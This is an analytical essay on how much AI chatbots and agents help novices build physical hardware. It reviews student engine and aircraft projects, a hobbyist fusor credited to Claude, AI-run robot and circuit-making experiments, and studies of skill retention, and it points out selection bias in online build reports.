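An earlier student project gives a rough idea of what MIT students can do without AI, though its summary does not mention AI. *Design, Build, Ignite*, by Zhang, Whaples, Lin and colleagues, describes how a team of undergraduates and graduate students made and tested an entire small jet engine in the team's first year. The JARVIS finalists took about five months, but they could buy parts from outside manufacturers and had professors reviewing their work, so we can't credit AI with the difference. The earlier project's presenter, John Zhang, has the same name as the JARVIS teaching assistant. If they are the same person, the JARVIS teams had access to someone who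 had already built such an engine, as every successful laboratory in Collins's laser study did with lasers.

The department is describing its own project, which several aerospace companies sponsored, but it is frank about the failures, which makes the account more credible. Better evidence probably exists, because staff could see the students' prompts in Parley, along with the model used and the cost of each one. Researchers could match these records to the design decisions to find out when a model's suggestions were useful and when they misled a team.

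### Where the time went

JARVIS is more informative about where such projects get stuck. The teams that didn't drop out had an initial design within a week. The best two didn't have an engine that could run until sometime in the spring, and suppliers caused much of the delay for at least one of them.

Suppose that AI cut the design sprint from eight weeks to four. If the whole project took 20 weeks with AI, it would have taken 24 without it, so AI would have shortened it by only a sixth. To save much more time, AI would have to speed up manufacturing too, or help the team order the right part the first time. This is a rough illustration, because the students went back to their ordinary classes in February and the dates don't measure how many hours they spent on the engine.

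JARVIS doesn't show that AI could compress such projects "from years to weeks" in industry, as the department suggests. The students produced designs and test combustors within weeks, but the engines took months, and the earlier student team had needed no more than a year. The finding that manufacturing determined how fast the work went seems more reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing teams. It should apply best to machines that need precise metal parts from outside suppliers. Someone who can print every part at home would face different delays.

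### Did first-year students learn to program their own devices?

MIT AeroAstro reports what the teams built, but not whether anyone tested what the students could do afterwards without AI. A University of Virginia study comes closer to this question, though its students built much simpler machines. In *AI-assisted Arduino Coding in First-Year Engineering Team Projects*, Tian and Boback (2026) surveyed students who had spent about five weeks building prototypes around an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board that can read sensors and control motors. Each team of four or five had to design the circuit and mechanical parts and write the code.

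The study covered 59 students from the autumns of 2024 and 2025. Fourteen had never programmed, and 36 had never used Arduino's programming software. Students could choose whether to use AI, and 36 did, mostly ChatGPT. Of these AI users, 25 used it to explain code or syntax and 20 to find faults, while only eight had it write a complete program in one go.

Thirty of the 36 AI users said they understood most or all of their final code, and 29 said they had become more confident about debugging. But only seven said they could recreate the code without outside resources. Tian and Boback conclude that the students had become dependent on AI and that little skill had transferred.

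The answers don't quite support that conclusion. "Outside resources" included documentation as well as AI, and experienced programmers routinely look things up. A student who could rebuild her project with the Arduino manual but without a chatbot would have learned a useful skill, yet she would still have counted among the 29 who needed help. Tian and Boback also report this result only for the students who had used AI. If just as few of the other 23 could have recreated their code from memory, the figure would reflect how much people remember after a five-week project rather than any effect of AI.

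Those 23 students finished their projects without AI. Fifteen used online resources such as YouTube, and eight used Arduino's official documentation. Some of the AI users could probably have finished without AI too, but the 23 had chosen not to use it and may have been more confident to begin with. Their teammates who used AI may also have helped them.

Tian and Boback acknowledge that they relied on students' own reports and did not test anyone. The course required each student to demonstrate mastery of at least one component, such as a sensor or a motor, and to keep a journal of the code. That requirement could have provided a direct measure of skill, but they do not compare the results of AI users and non-users. In the second year, the course also gave students much fuller guidance on using AI, so the 36 users did not all have the same help.

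Tian and Boback cite an earlier comparison by Johnson, Doss and Estepp that better supports their worry. Beginners who wrote their own Arduino programs ended up with more programming ability, and more confidence in it, than beginners who used ChatGPT. Twenty-two of the Virginia students said that AI let them write more ambitious programs, but only 13 said they spent the time they saved on other parts of the project, such as the circuit or the mechanical design. Both studies concern code, the part of a hardware project that a language model can do most directly, so neither shows whether AI made anyone better at working with their hands.

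### AI at a student aircraft competition

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) runs Design/Build/Fly, an annual contest in which university teams build radio-controlled aircraft and fly them on set missions. Strong winds crashed some aircraft at the April 2026 contest in Kansas, so a good design on paper was not enough. The event drew 1,179 students on 89 teams, far more than JARVIS, and its rules do not prohibit AI.

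A reporter for the institute's magazine, Aerospace America, asked ten of the leading teams about their use of AI. Only two believed that none of their members had used it for research or design. The students mostly described asking ChatGPT or Claude about specific problems early on, and several stressed that AI had no part in the final aircraft.

The winning team, from the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia, used AI for limited early research. Brian Kleva, who wrote software to optimise the team's design, said it was useful for quick insights but not yet reliable enough to be competitive, and that he never copied and pasted from it. In Aerospace America's *University of Ljubljana tops the competition at AIAA's Design/Build/Fly*, the team's captain credits thousands of simulations and programs the students wrote themselves. The University of Southern California, which won the prize for the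 best report, also relied on its own optimisation software.

We can't tell from these ten teams whether AI helps, because the reporter spoke to leading teams and we don't know whether those near the bottom used AI more, less or in the same way. The students also had some reason to play down their use, since the organisers search the written reports for plagiarism and judges look for signs of AI-generated text. Rob Roedts, an organiser and an executive at the aircraft manufacturer Cirrus, said the organisers were starting to worry that AI was writing more of the reports than the students were.

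Some students may not have known how much their own team relied on AI. The captain of the University of California, Los Angeles team, which AIAA (2026) lists in third place, told Aerospace America that AI played a smaller part than one might expect, but added that members had worked on separate parts of the challenge and "only they know what they did". The Virginia study suggests that this lack of knowledge is common, since only 14 of its 36 AI users had discussed their use with teammates.

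Roedts also said that he had not seen AI propose a new solution. Ed Feltrop, another organiser, who manages aerodynamics at Textron Aviation, thought that AI could help produce "a pretty good design" but nothing original, and that a person would still have to check the work. Originality matters in a contest where the best teams are looking for an advantage over each other, but a beginner may need only an ordinary design that works. A model that can explain one could help her a great deal. She would still have to build it, perhaps without the workshop and experienced teammates that these students had.

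## What do hobbyists' records of AI-assisted builds prove?

Hobbyists usually work at home, without a university workshop or professors who review their plans every week. A hobbyist who builds something difficult with a chatbot therefore seems to be better evidence of what a novice can do alone than a student team is. The best-known case is Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a mathematics student at the University of Waterloo, who built a fusor in 2024.

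A fusor is a tabletop device that uses an electric field to drive heavy hydrogen nuclei into each other so that a few fuse. It uses far more energy than it releases, so hobbyists build one as a demonstration. In August 2024 Nazoordeen, then 20, announced on X that he had built one in his bedroom "with zero hardware experience", and he credited Anthropic's Claude. If his account were complete, Claude would have replaced a good deal of training in a few weeks.

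### A glow in August, a claim of fusion in January

TechSpot reported that the August device produced a plasma, a glowing gas whose atoms have lost electrons, but no fusion and no neutrons. Neutrons are particles that escape when nuclei fuse, and builders have to detect them to prove that fusion has happened. TweakTown's *This man just achieved nuclear fusion on his kitchen bench* quotes a January 2025 post in which Nazoordeen wrote that this first device had been "nowhere near capable" of fusion.

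In between, the programme for his October 2024 conference talk, *From Science Fiction to Garage Science*, promised "lessons learned from achieving fusion". He had not achieved fusion by then, so the programme would have misled readers about what the device could do. Perhaps the organisers wrote this, or perhaps he expected to have finished before the talk.

He built a second device in January 2025, livestreamed the work for 36 hours and announced that it had achieved fusion. His evidence was a bubble counter, an instrument in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. A reading from one can be good evidence if the builder also shows how he took it. Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor* says cautiously that he "tried to offer up some proof". Zafar's *Man Allegedly Achieves Nuclear Fusion At Home In $3,000* has "allegedly" in the headline but states the achievement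 as fact in the first sentence. None of these three accounts mentions anyone else checking the result.

Some of the coverage also got the basic physics wrong. TweakTown wrote that Nazoordeen wanted to split atoms, which is the opposite of fusion, and TechSpot likened his first device to a tokamak, a very different machine that holds its plasma with magnets. These reports are useful as a record of what he said and when, but they add little evidence beyond his own word that the device worked.

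A home-built fusor can be tested independently. *First in fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes a test of one that belonged to Aidan McMillan, a schoolboy in Dallas. Carl Willis, a nuclear engineer at the University of New Mexico, travelled there with his own detector and measured at least 150,000 neutrons per second, while Robert Dwyer, a researcher at Los Alamos, watched remotely. Nazoordeen's second device may well have worked too, since many amateurs have succeeded, but the public evidence for it is weaker.

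### The people behind "zero hardware experience"

Nazoordeen had built things before the fusor. As a teenager he made greenhouses, which his speaker biography describes as large-scale hydroponic greenhouses in Sri Lanka. Shortly before the fusor, he helped a designer build solar-powered A-frame houses. He told Core Memory that this was his first real experience of sawing, and that everything he learned there "ended up being directly used with the fusor".

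At the same event he met Olivia Li, an engineer who had built a fusor in a New York apartment the year before. She told him about fusor.net, where amateurs have shared advice on these devices for decades. He then contacted dozens of people who had tried to build one. They gave him advice and warned him about their own mistakes, and he learned that the high voltage or the X-rays could kill him. TechSpot adds that engineers on campus helped him, and Zafar says two friends joined him for the work in January.

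He did not hide any of this, and much of it comes from his own interviews. He may have used "zero hardware experience" to mean that he had never worked with electronics or vacuum equipment, which could well be true. But a reader who saw only the post would picture a student working with no help except a chatbot's.

Nazoordeen had talked to far more earlier builders than most of the physicists in Collins's laser study had, so his success is not evidence against Collins's findings. That much contact might have been enough for him to succeed without AI.

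### Schoolchildren had already done it

Amateurs were building fusors more than twenty years before ChatGPT. According to Popular Science's *How To Build A Home Fusion Reactor*, Richard Hull's device in 1999 was the first outside a research laboratory to achieve verified fusion. MPR News' *Do-it-yourself reactor* (2010) reported that Mark Suppes of New York was the 38th private person to succeed. According to element14 Community, a site for electronics enthusiasts, Jackson Oswalt achieved fusion in 2018 at age 12, after learning from videos, online lectures and forums.

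Hull keeps a public register of these builders on fusor.net. By January 2024 it listed more than 90 people and teams who had proved they achieved fusion. All but about half a dozen had done so before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The register also has a separate list of those who did it while still at school.

Few of these people were novices working alone. Hull's rules let them accept money, equipment and professional guidance, and one group of high-school students had a graduate nuclear engineer among its mentors. WHYY's *South Jersey teen's love of science leads him to build nuclear fusor* describes Steven Udotong, a 16-year-old who had not yet finished his device. He used the forum, but his mother was also a physicist and his father an engineer. The register therefore shows what people could do with the internet and human help. Nazoordeen had both, so this is the right comparison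 for him.

A device like his first one, which only glows, is much easier to make. In 2020 MIT ran a workshop where students and staff, working in pairs, completed 14 of them. *IAP fusor workshop inaugurates Nuclear Maker Space* reports that each pair had only six hours of class and that every pair got a plasma. Staff had already made part of each device and kept the voltage too low for fusion, partly for safety. Instructors showed students how to use unfamiliar tools, then let them do the work alongside the instructors.

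The instructor, Willy Burke, had learned to build a fusor from an undergraduate a few years earlier. Willis had helped Dwyer with his fusor when Dwyer was a teenager, long before the two of them checked McMillan's. In this small field, people often learn from somebody who has already built one.

### What could AI have added?

Nazoordeen said he used Claude to work through forum documents, emails and call transcripts, find faults, and help with safety. He said Claude "helped a ton" once it had the datasheets for his components. He used OpenAI's o1 pro for complicated questions about wiring and assembly.

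A model could help by comparing Nazoordeen's problem with what several experienced people had said about theirs, although much of the expertise would still have come from those people. Dozens of builders had given him advice, and no one person could have remembered all of it or been available whenever something went wrong. He found leaks in his vacuum system the most annoying part of the first build. Taylor Wilson, who built a fusor at 14, told Popular Science that vacuum work was "almost a black art" with few sources to learn from.

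The most plausible benefit is speed. Nazoordeen went from a device that could only glow to a claim of fusion in about five months. He assembled the second device in under two days, after weeks of collecting what he needed. McMillan took about four years, and Dwyer took two.

However, McMillan began at age eight and worked under adult supervision, mainly at weekends and in the holidays, while Dwyer was a teenager at school. Nazoordeen was an adult with friends to help, and he had already built one device. The MIT students made a simpler device in six hours without AI, so a short build time alone doesn't show that AI helped. We would learn more by comparing Nazoordeen's hours and attempts with those of somebody his age who had the same contacts but no model.

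The low cost doesn't settle the question either. Nazoordeen spent about $3,000 on the second device. Udotong and his mother had also spent a little more than $3,000, and he said builders who rushed had spent over $10,000. Zafar attributes part of Nazoordeen's saving to guides that were already public.

AI may also have helped him keep going, perhaps because he could always ask a model for the next step. Li wrote that many people had told her they were excited about building a fusor, but that he was the only one who had done it. He may equally have been unusually determined, and he had decided to build a fusor before he put his notes into Claude.

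### Guitar pedals and other ordinary projects

Guitar effects pedals, small boxes that change the sound of an electric guitar, are a more typical hobby project than fusors. In October 2026, Armitage's *I asked ChatGPT to build me a $1,000 effects pedal* presented a unit that runs PiPedal. PiPedal is free software that turns a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, into a unit with many effects.

Other people had done most of the engineering beforehand. *PiPedal Grants Guitar Effects, Amp Emulation, And More* (Papp, 2026) introduces the same software to hobbyists as a change from the days when even a modest collection of pedals was expensive. TONE3000, which provides a library of recorded amplifier and pedal sounds, says that PiPedal comes with ready-made settings. Its own instructions take the user from installing the software to playing in six short steps. A chatbot might save someone a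 search for the right software, but a person who already knew about PiPedal would have little left to ask.

Raspberry Pi Official Magazine describes a harder version of the project. Raphaël, a 24-year-old software engineer, made his own pedal from a Raspberry Pi and a USB audio card, apparently without a chatbot. He spent about half his time on it for four months. He was comfortable with the software, but found soldering and cutting wood "the real hard part". On the evidence so far, a model would have helped him least with those jobs. The magazine's reviewers, who had almost no soldering experience either, found a pedal kit straightforward to assemble, presumably because somebody else had chosen the parts and written the instructions.

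The table compares these projects with the two fusors. A dash marks missing information.

| Project | Earlier skill | Human help | Ready-made parts | Outside checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armitage's effects unit, with ChatGPT | – | – | Computer, software, settings, sound library | – | Assembled unit |
| Nazoordeen's second fusor, with Claude and o1 pro | Greenhouses, houses, one earlier device | Dozens of builders, engineers, friends | Bought components | None reported | Fusion announced |
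| McMillan's fusor | None at first | Parents and other adults | Mostly bought components | Expert with his own detector | Fusion confirmed |
| Raphaël's pedal | Software, no hardware | – | Computer, audio card | – | Worked, but the first case was too small |
| Pedal kit | Almost no soldering | Other users' shared code | Complete kit | Magazine's own test | Easy to assemble |

Raphaël built much more of his pedal himself, so the four-month difference between his project and Armitage's doesn't show that ChatGPT saves that much time.

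### Two failures that somebody recorded

Failures are harder to find, but one appears in *ChatGTP and Pedal Electronics*, a thread on a forum for pedal builders. A member spent about 90 minutes discussing a circuit with ChatGPT. The written answers were detailed and mostly accurate, and the description of where to place each component was "spot on". But when he asked for a circuit diagram, ChatGPT produced a picture so poor that it became a joke in the thread.

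The hobbyist could tell which answers were right, so he evidently knew something about circuits. A beginner might have trusted the picture because the text was so good. The hobbyist might also have been able to build the pedal from the text alone, in which case the failure was limited to the picture.

Newer models may not have this problem. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, as able to lay out a complete circuit board from a finished diagram in professional design software. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, asks whether it can do this outside controlled conditions, unlike most earlier tools for automatic layout. Even with a perfect layout, the builder would still have to assemble the board and find any faults.

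In the other failure, ChatGPT recommended the wrong resistor to a WireWay participant for her own project. We know about it because she took part in a study, and most people who choose the wrong resistor at home never talk to a researcher.

### Why online records flatter the builder

People have little reason to publish a failed project. It is unfinished, there is nothing impressive to film, and the maker may be embarrassed or tired of it. In *If At First You Don't Succeed…*, Williams (2026) urges readers of the hobbyist site Hackaday to document what went wrong anyway, so that someone else can continue the work. He praises a maker who posted two videos about smoothing 3D-printed objects with a laser, even though the method did not yet work as the maker wanted. His appeal suggests that most people do not already post such records.

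Accounts of these builds also tend to leave out human help and earlier experience. A short post has no room to describe dozens of phone calls and emails, and builders may not think of earlier hobbies as relevant experience. In 2024, "I built this with AI" was more newsworthy than "I built this with advice from a forum", although both could describe the same project. We should therefore expect builders and reporters to mention the model more reliably than the people who helped.

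It can also be unclear what counts as working. Raphaël joked that he had filmed his first guitar pedal from a particular angle to hide a 5 mm gap in the case. A gap like that hardly matters in a pedal. But a fusor is meant to produce fusion, and devices that only produce a glow have also been publicly called fusors.

The fusor community has handled this problem with fixed tests. In 2020 Hull removed everyone from the list of people who had made a plasma and wrote stricter rules for getting back on, to exclude what he called "the dabbler with a glow in a jar". People who claim fusion have to supply photographs and full data, and other members may question them. Hull told Popular Science that claims usually fall short in how the builder detected the neutrons. Livestream viewers can't easily spot that kind of mistake.

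### Twenty posts from a thousand attempts

Suppose that 1,000 novices try to build something difficult with a model's help, and only 20 succeed. If those 20 each post a video and the rest post nothing, someone who follows the subject will see 20 impressive builds and no failures. These biases may lead that person to conclude that a novice with a chatbot has a good chance of success, when the success rate was 2%.

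Knowing the true success rate would correct that impression, but uplift also depends on the success rate without AI. Each of the four possibilities below would produce the same 20 videos from people with AI.

| Invented result without AI | Success rate without AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 finish | 1% | 2 |
| 20 of 1,000 finish | 2% | 1 |
| 20 of 500 finish | 4% | 0.5 |
| 4 of 200 finish | 2% | 1 |

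AI appears to double the success rate in the first case and halve it in the third. The first result would be uncertain even with complete records, because its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.94 to 4.3. People who choose to use AI may also differ from those who don't, as the MIT students did.

In the last case the risk ratio is 1, so AI did not improve anyone's chances once they had started. But if only 200 people would have tried without it, and the other 800 tried because a chatbot made the project seem possible, AI would have led to 16 more finished devices. That increase would be welcome in teaching but worrying if the devices were dangerous. A randomised trial would miss this effect because it recruits both groups to attempt the task.

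We would also need to know what share of successful builders post about their builds, both with and without AI. If 20 people succeed in each group, and everyone who used AI posts but only half of the others do, there will be 20 posts about builds with AI and 10 about builds without it, so AI will seem twice as effective even if it made no difference.

Companies' figures do not fill these gaps. Tinkered's *Build, Simulate & Deploy Hardware with AI*, the home page of a service that designs electronic devices, advertises "150K+ makers turning ideas into working devices". This count of makers could include many people who typed in an idea and never bought a part, so we can't tell from it how many devices worked.

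### Counting people when they start

The fusor community came close to collecting the data needed to calculate a success rate. When Popular Science described the forum's member list, the list had a level called Scroungers for people just starting to gather components. It therefore included people before anyone knew whether they would succeed. If researchers had followed everyone on the list, they could have worked out what share achieved fusion and compared that share before and after language models became common.

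Hull's register of successes is a rougher check. From 2015 to 2023, it added two to seven people or teams a year who had proved they achieved fusion. If models have made the work much easier, that yearly number should have risen noticeably since then. A rise would not prove that AI caused it, because Nazoordeen's publicity may have inspired people to try, and parts may have become cheaper or easier to find. If the number has not risen, a large effect would be hard to believe, unless people who rely on chatbots no longer join the forum.

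For more ordinary projects, a hobby site could ask people to register a build before they start and to say what they have already made, who is helping them and what the finished object has to do. It could contact everyone six months later, including those who had stopped posting. If some makers agreed to share their chats, researchers could better judge whether the model had solved a problem or only repeated advice that somebody on the forum had already given.

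## When does AI replace hands-on skill instead of teaching it?

A finished device does not show whether its builder learned to make it (skill transfer) or whether something else did the skilled parts (skill substitution). Few studies of physical building record who did what or test people again without the model, so much of the evidence comes from tasks done on a screen.

### Two teams and a robot dog

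In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked eight of its researchers and engineers to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots. The company split them at random into two teams of four, one with Claude and one with only the internet. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes three stages. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to program the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

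The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself, though the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers then gave them a hint. Without the hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been wider.

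However, the Claude team may have learned less. Members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software. The Claude team had produced about nine times as much code, probably more than four people could read closely in a day. The team without Claude asked 44% more questions while working. Once they had a video feed, they also wrote their steering program faster than the Claude team did, although the program showed the operator only occasional still images and was awkward to use.

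This is weak evidence because there was only one team on each side, so a single bad guess could decide the result. Anthropic was also testing its own product on staff who used it every day. Several members of the team without Claude found working without it strange, and some felt their coding was less sharp than it used to be. Anthropic expects people less used to AI would have shown a smaller difference.

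### The same tasks with no team

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (June 2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, later attempted the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

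Before the 2025 experiment, the company tested whether the Claude model of the time could do the tasks alone, but it failed because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues describe a pattern in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work alone. By the last stage, a person can control the robot from a laptop after learning little more than how to approve a command.

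The model's program moved the robot behind the ball but pushed the ball with too little control to steer it home. The Claude team's program had failed at the same point. People using the controller, however, could nudge the ball home after some practice by watching where it rolled and correcting their next push. They had a skill that they could not turn into a program within the day, which is close to how Collins describes somatic tacit knowledge. A researcher with more robotics experience did later write a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do so too, given more time and supporting software.

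Someone else had designed and built the robot, so these experiments tested the programming of a finished machine. They did not even test the low-level control that moves its legs. Anthropic itself says that designing and building new hardware is different from controlling existing hardware.

A later experiment shows that it is becoming hard to tell what people can do without AI. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* compared models with a human baseline on five software tasks for flying a small drone indoors. The people who set the baseline used coding agents, as engineers now normally do. In ten simulated runs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached the baseline at least once on four of the tasks, but its average reached it on only three. The two companies say the baseline is neither the minimum people can do unassisted nor the maximum people and AI can do together. It is a sensible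 standard for testing whether a model can replace a team that uses modern tools, but it can't be used to measure uplift because nobody did the tasks without AI.

### From a typed request to a circuit

In electronics, some tools have begun to take over the building as well as the design. Rutgers School of Engineering describes Impromptu, a final-year project by four of its students. The user types a description of a circuit, and a group of language models proposes a design. A circuit simulator checks the design, and a motorised frame places the parts and connections on a breadboard. The process takes about two minutes, and the students had a budget of $300. The university does not give a success rate or say how complicated the circuits were. The machine also does no soldering, one of the jobs beginners find hardest, because a breadboard doesn't need it.

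Estimates of how often such designs are right vary widely. In *pcbGPT*, King, Kehrberg and colleagues (2026) let models search a library of parts, read datasheets and repair their own mistakes. On 20 design tasks, the best model drew a correct circuit diagram at the first attempt 90% of the time, and 72% of the time on the hardest five. In *HWE-Bench*, Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026) took 300 tasks from real projects shared online, and their best model passed only 8.15%. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in the help the models had and in how each team judged success. King and colleagues compared the diagrams with reference designs, whereas Qiu and colleagues also ran theirs in a simulator, but neither team built the circuits.

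A novice would find the mistakes hard to spot. King and colleagues examined 115 diagrams that a human grader judged would not work. In 59%, a supporting component was missing, unnecessary or of the wrong type, and in 40% the connections between parts of the circuit were wrong. The overall plan was usually sound, so the diagram would have looked convincing. King and colleagues intend their tool for people who know enough about hardware to check its work.

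Older models also struggled to turn a correct list of connections into a breadboard layout that somebody could build. In *PCEval* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 66% of the connection lists right but only 14% of the layouts. One teacher interviewed for the paper said AI can't help with the circuit itself, because it's not as if "an arm can suddenly pop out and build the circuit".

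By November 2026, Zhou, Hong and colleagues at the University of Georgia had put Claude Opus 5.5 in charge of a robot arm, a circuit-board printer, a component-placing machine and two measuring instruments (*JARVIS*, 2026). The system is unrelated to the MIT challenge of the same name. When someone asked for a notch filter, a circuit that blocks a narrow band of frequencies, the model decided that the filter should remove mains hum, set the numerical requirements, designed the board and rehearsed the job in a simulation of the bench. After a person approved the plan, it made and tested the board in 2 hours 39 minutes. Nobody touched the equipment during that time, though someone stood by the emergency stop.

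During the run, the printer failed to detect one of its tools. The model had the arm remove and reseat the tool until the printer detected it, much as a technician would. The finished board removed more hum than required but failed one of the model's own checks because it weakened very low frequencies too much. The simulation had predicted that the board would pass. The model traced the problem to the electrical load on the board's output and drew a new design. Zhou and colleagues describe only one run, with a simple board of eight resistors and capacitors, but on that run the system did nearly everything we would normally call skilled work.

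### What is left for the person?

A person using King and colleagues' tool still has to check the diagram, lay out the board, assemble it and find any faults. A user of the Georgia system has to say what she wants, agree to a plan and have access to a bench that few hobbyists could afford. Somebody also has to install the machines and keep them supplied. Some of the skill has moved to the people who make and maintain the equipment. Relying on other people's skill can cause delays, as the MIT students found when they depended on outside manufacturers for engine parts.

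The person who approved the plan in Georgia typed, "I checked your plan, I agree, pls continue." A novice could type the same sentence without being able to check the plan. She would also have to trust the model's decisions about what the filter should remove and how much, since the original request specified neither. Judging whether a plan is good enough may be the last skilled step left to the person, and it is easy to skip without noticing.

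Most people don't have a robot arm, so they still have to do the manual work themselves. The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) struggled with soldering, wiring, gluing and sawing, even though they were experts in their own fields. When they imagined better AI, several pictured a robot with an extra pair of eyes and hands.

For some simple objects, an ordinary workshop machine already does most of the manual work. *FabDreamer* (2026) describes software that helps people turn a picture into layers for a laser cutter. In one test, all ten novices produced designs that were successfully cut and assembled, and none of them needed to learn to cut by hand. The test had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have succeeded with ordinary software.

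People sometimes prefer to build things themselves. In *Prompt-to-Product* (2025), a small group tried a system in which AI designed toy-brick models and two robot arms assembled them. Participants preferred to have the robots build several models, but slightly preferred to build a single one themselves. A hobbyist who builds for pleasure may therefore learn more than someone who only wants the object, even if both have the same tools.

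### What do people keep when the AI is gone?

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this with software developers in a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026. They recruited 52 developers, mostly junior, and asked them to write two short programs in the programming language Python, using a library of ready-made code that was new to them. They randomly chose which developers could use an AI assistant that could write correct solutions to both tasks on request.

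Anthropic reports that developers who used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz minutes later, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people without AI ran into about three errors each while working, while people with it ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned to find faults by fixing their own errors. This fits Polanyi's view that pupils discover part of a skill by trying to carry out instructions themselves.

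The researchers also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
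| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix faults may have already been weaker programmers, which would explain why they were slowest and scored lowest. Still, the seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, so having an assistant does not seem to prevent learning.

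Other research also suggests that how people use the assistant matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who could use AI while studying gained about a quarter more on an unaided test than students who could not. A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Here too, students chose how to use the assistant.

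Using AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. In experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost access to AI solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. In a reading test with 168 participants, they solved 76% of the problems, while the other group solved 89%. If the effect lasts beyond a single session, it could matter a great deal to builders. The Glasgow physicists needed months of patience, and they said it was the main thing they had learned from their Russian visitor.

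### Good plans, weaker results

AI can also help people make a plan they are not equipped to carry out. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied this at a British trading firm in *The GenAI Wall Effect*. They asked employees to plan an article for the company's website and then write it. Some were web analysts, who wrote such articles as part of their job. Others worked in marketing, software development or data science.

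*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports grades for 78 participants' work with AI. The technology specialists' plans averaged 4.05 out of 5, about the same as the analysts' 4.12, but their finished articles averaged 3.42, compared with the analysts' 3.96. Marketing staff, whose usual work was closer to the task, did about as well as the analysts on both.

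The researchers conclude that AI helps outsiders more with planning than with execution, and more when their own job is close to the new one. They attribute this to outsiders lacking the experience to interpret the advice and act on it. The technology specialists may also have cared less about writing a good article, since it was not their job.

A similar division appeared at MIT, where initial engine designs came much sooner than working engines. This pattern may not hold generally, because in the Cambridge laboratory trial many novices with models had a plan for the DNA task that could not work. The models may have been much better at outlining an article than at choosing pieces of DNA.

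### How far can screen work stand in for manual work?

The developers and the technology specialists didn't have to use physical tools. "Execution" at the trading firm meant writing, which a language model can do by itself. We therefore can't infer from these studies how well someone will solder or use a lathe after building something with AI.

The finding about faults is the most likely to carry over to hardware. Finding a fault in a circuit, like finding one in a program, involves guessing at a cause and testing the guess. A novice who hands every fault to a model gets less practice at this, whether the fault is in her code or in her wiring. She may not notice that she lacks the skill until she meets a fault the model can't find.

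Manual skill is different because an ordinary chatbot can't do the practice for the learner. It can write a whole program, but somebody who asks it how to solder still has to make every joint. By the fiftieth, she will probably have improved, even if she doesn't understand the circuit. So a novice who builds with a chatbot might acquire manual skill but learn little about planning or fault-finding. That would be surprising, because people usually assume that manual skill is what AI can't help a person gain. If a machine like the one in Georgia also did the assembly, she wouldn't practise the manual skill either. None of these studies tested that prediction.

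Live guidance falls in between, because the learner makes the movements while a system corrects them. Movement researchers have long warned that frequent feedback can improve performance during practice but leave people less skilled afterwards, if they rely on it instead of their own senses. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), people assembling parts by hand moved more smoothly with full guidance than with less, but the researchers did not test what participants retained. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) reviews systems that display instructions over a worker's view of the job. These systems make assembly faster and reduce errors, but few studies have measured whether the skill lasts.

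Xu and colleagues found that novice welders who trained first with the helmet kept up their performance after moving on to ordinary videos. Correcting someone's hand movements therefore doesn't necessarily make them dependent on the correction, at least in the short term.

### Judging people by what they built

A finished build can make its builder look more capable than she is. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they did later without it. For a builder, the gap shows up when a company withdraws the model, the next job is slightly different or the device breaks. If she only approved commands, she may also have little to teach others beyond recommending the tool.

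Testing builders without their tools can understate what they can achieve. The team with Claude might have failed a quiz on the robot's software, yet they still had the more capable robot. As long as people keep their tools, they can achieve more as the tools improve, even if they learn nothing. In Project Fetch, a model needed under ten minutes, less than a year after a team had needed three hours. A result for "novices with AI" therefore applies to a particular model and particular equipment.

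Uplift trials can miss this kind of progress if they require novices to do every step themselves. The Cambridge trial, for example, measured how much a model's advice helped people do laboratory work by hand, not how much of that work they could have handed to a machine or a supplier.

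## Which barriers to hazardous hardware remain?

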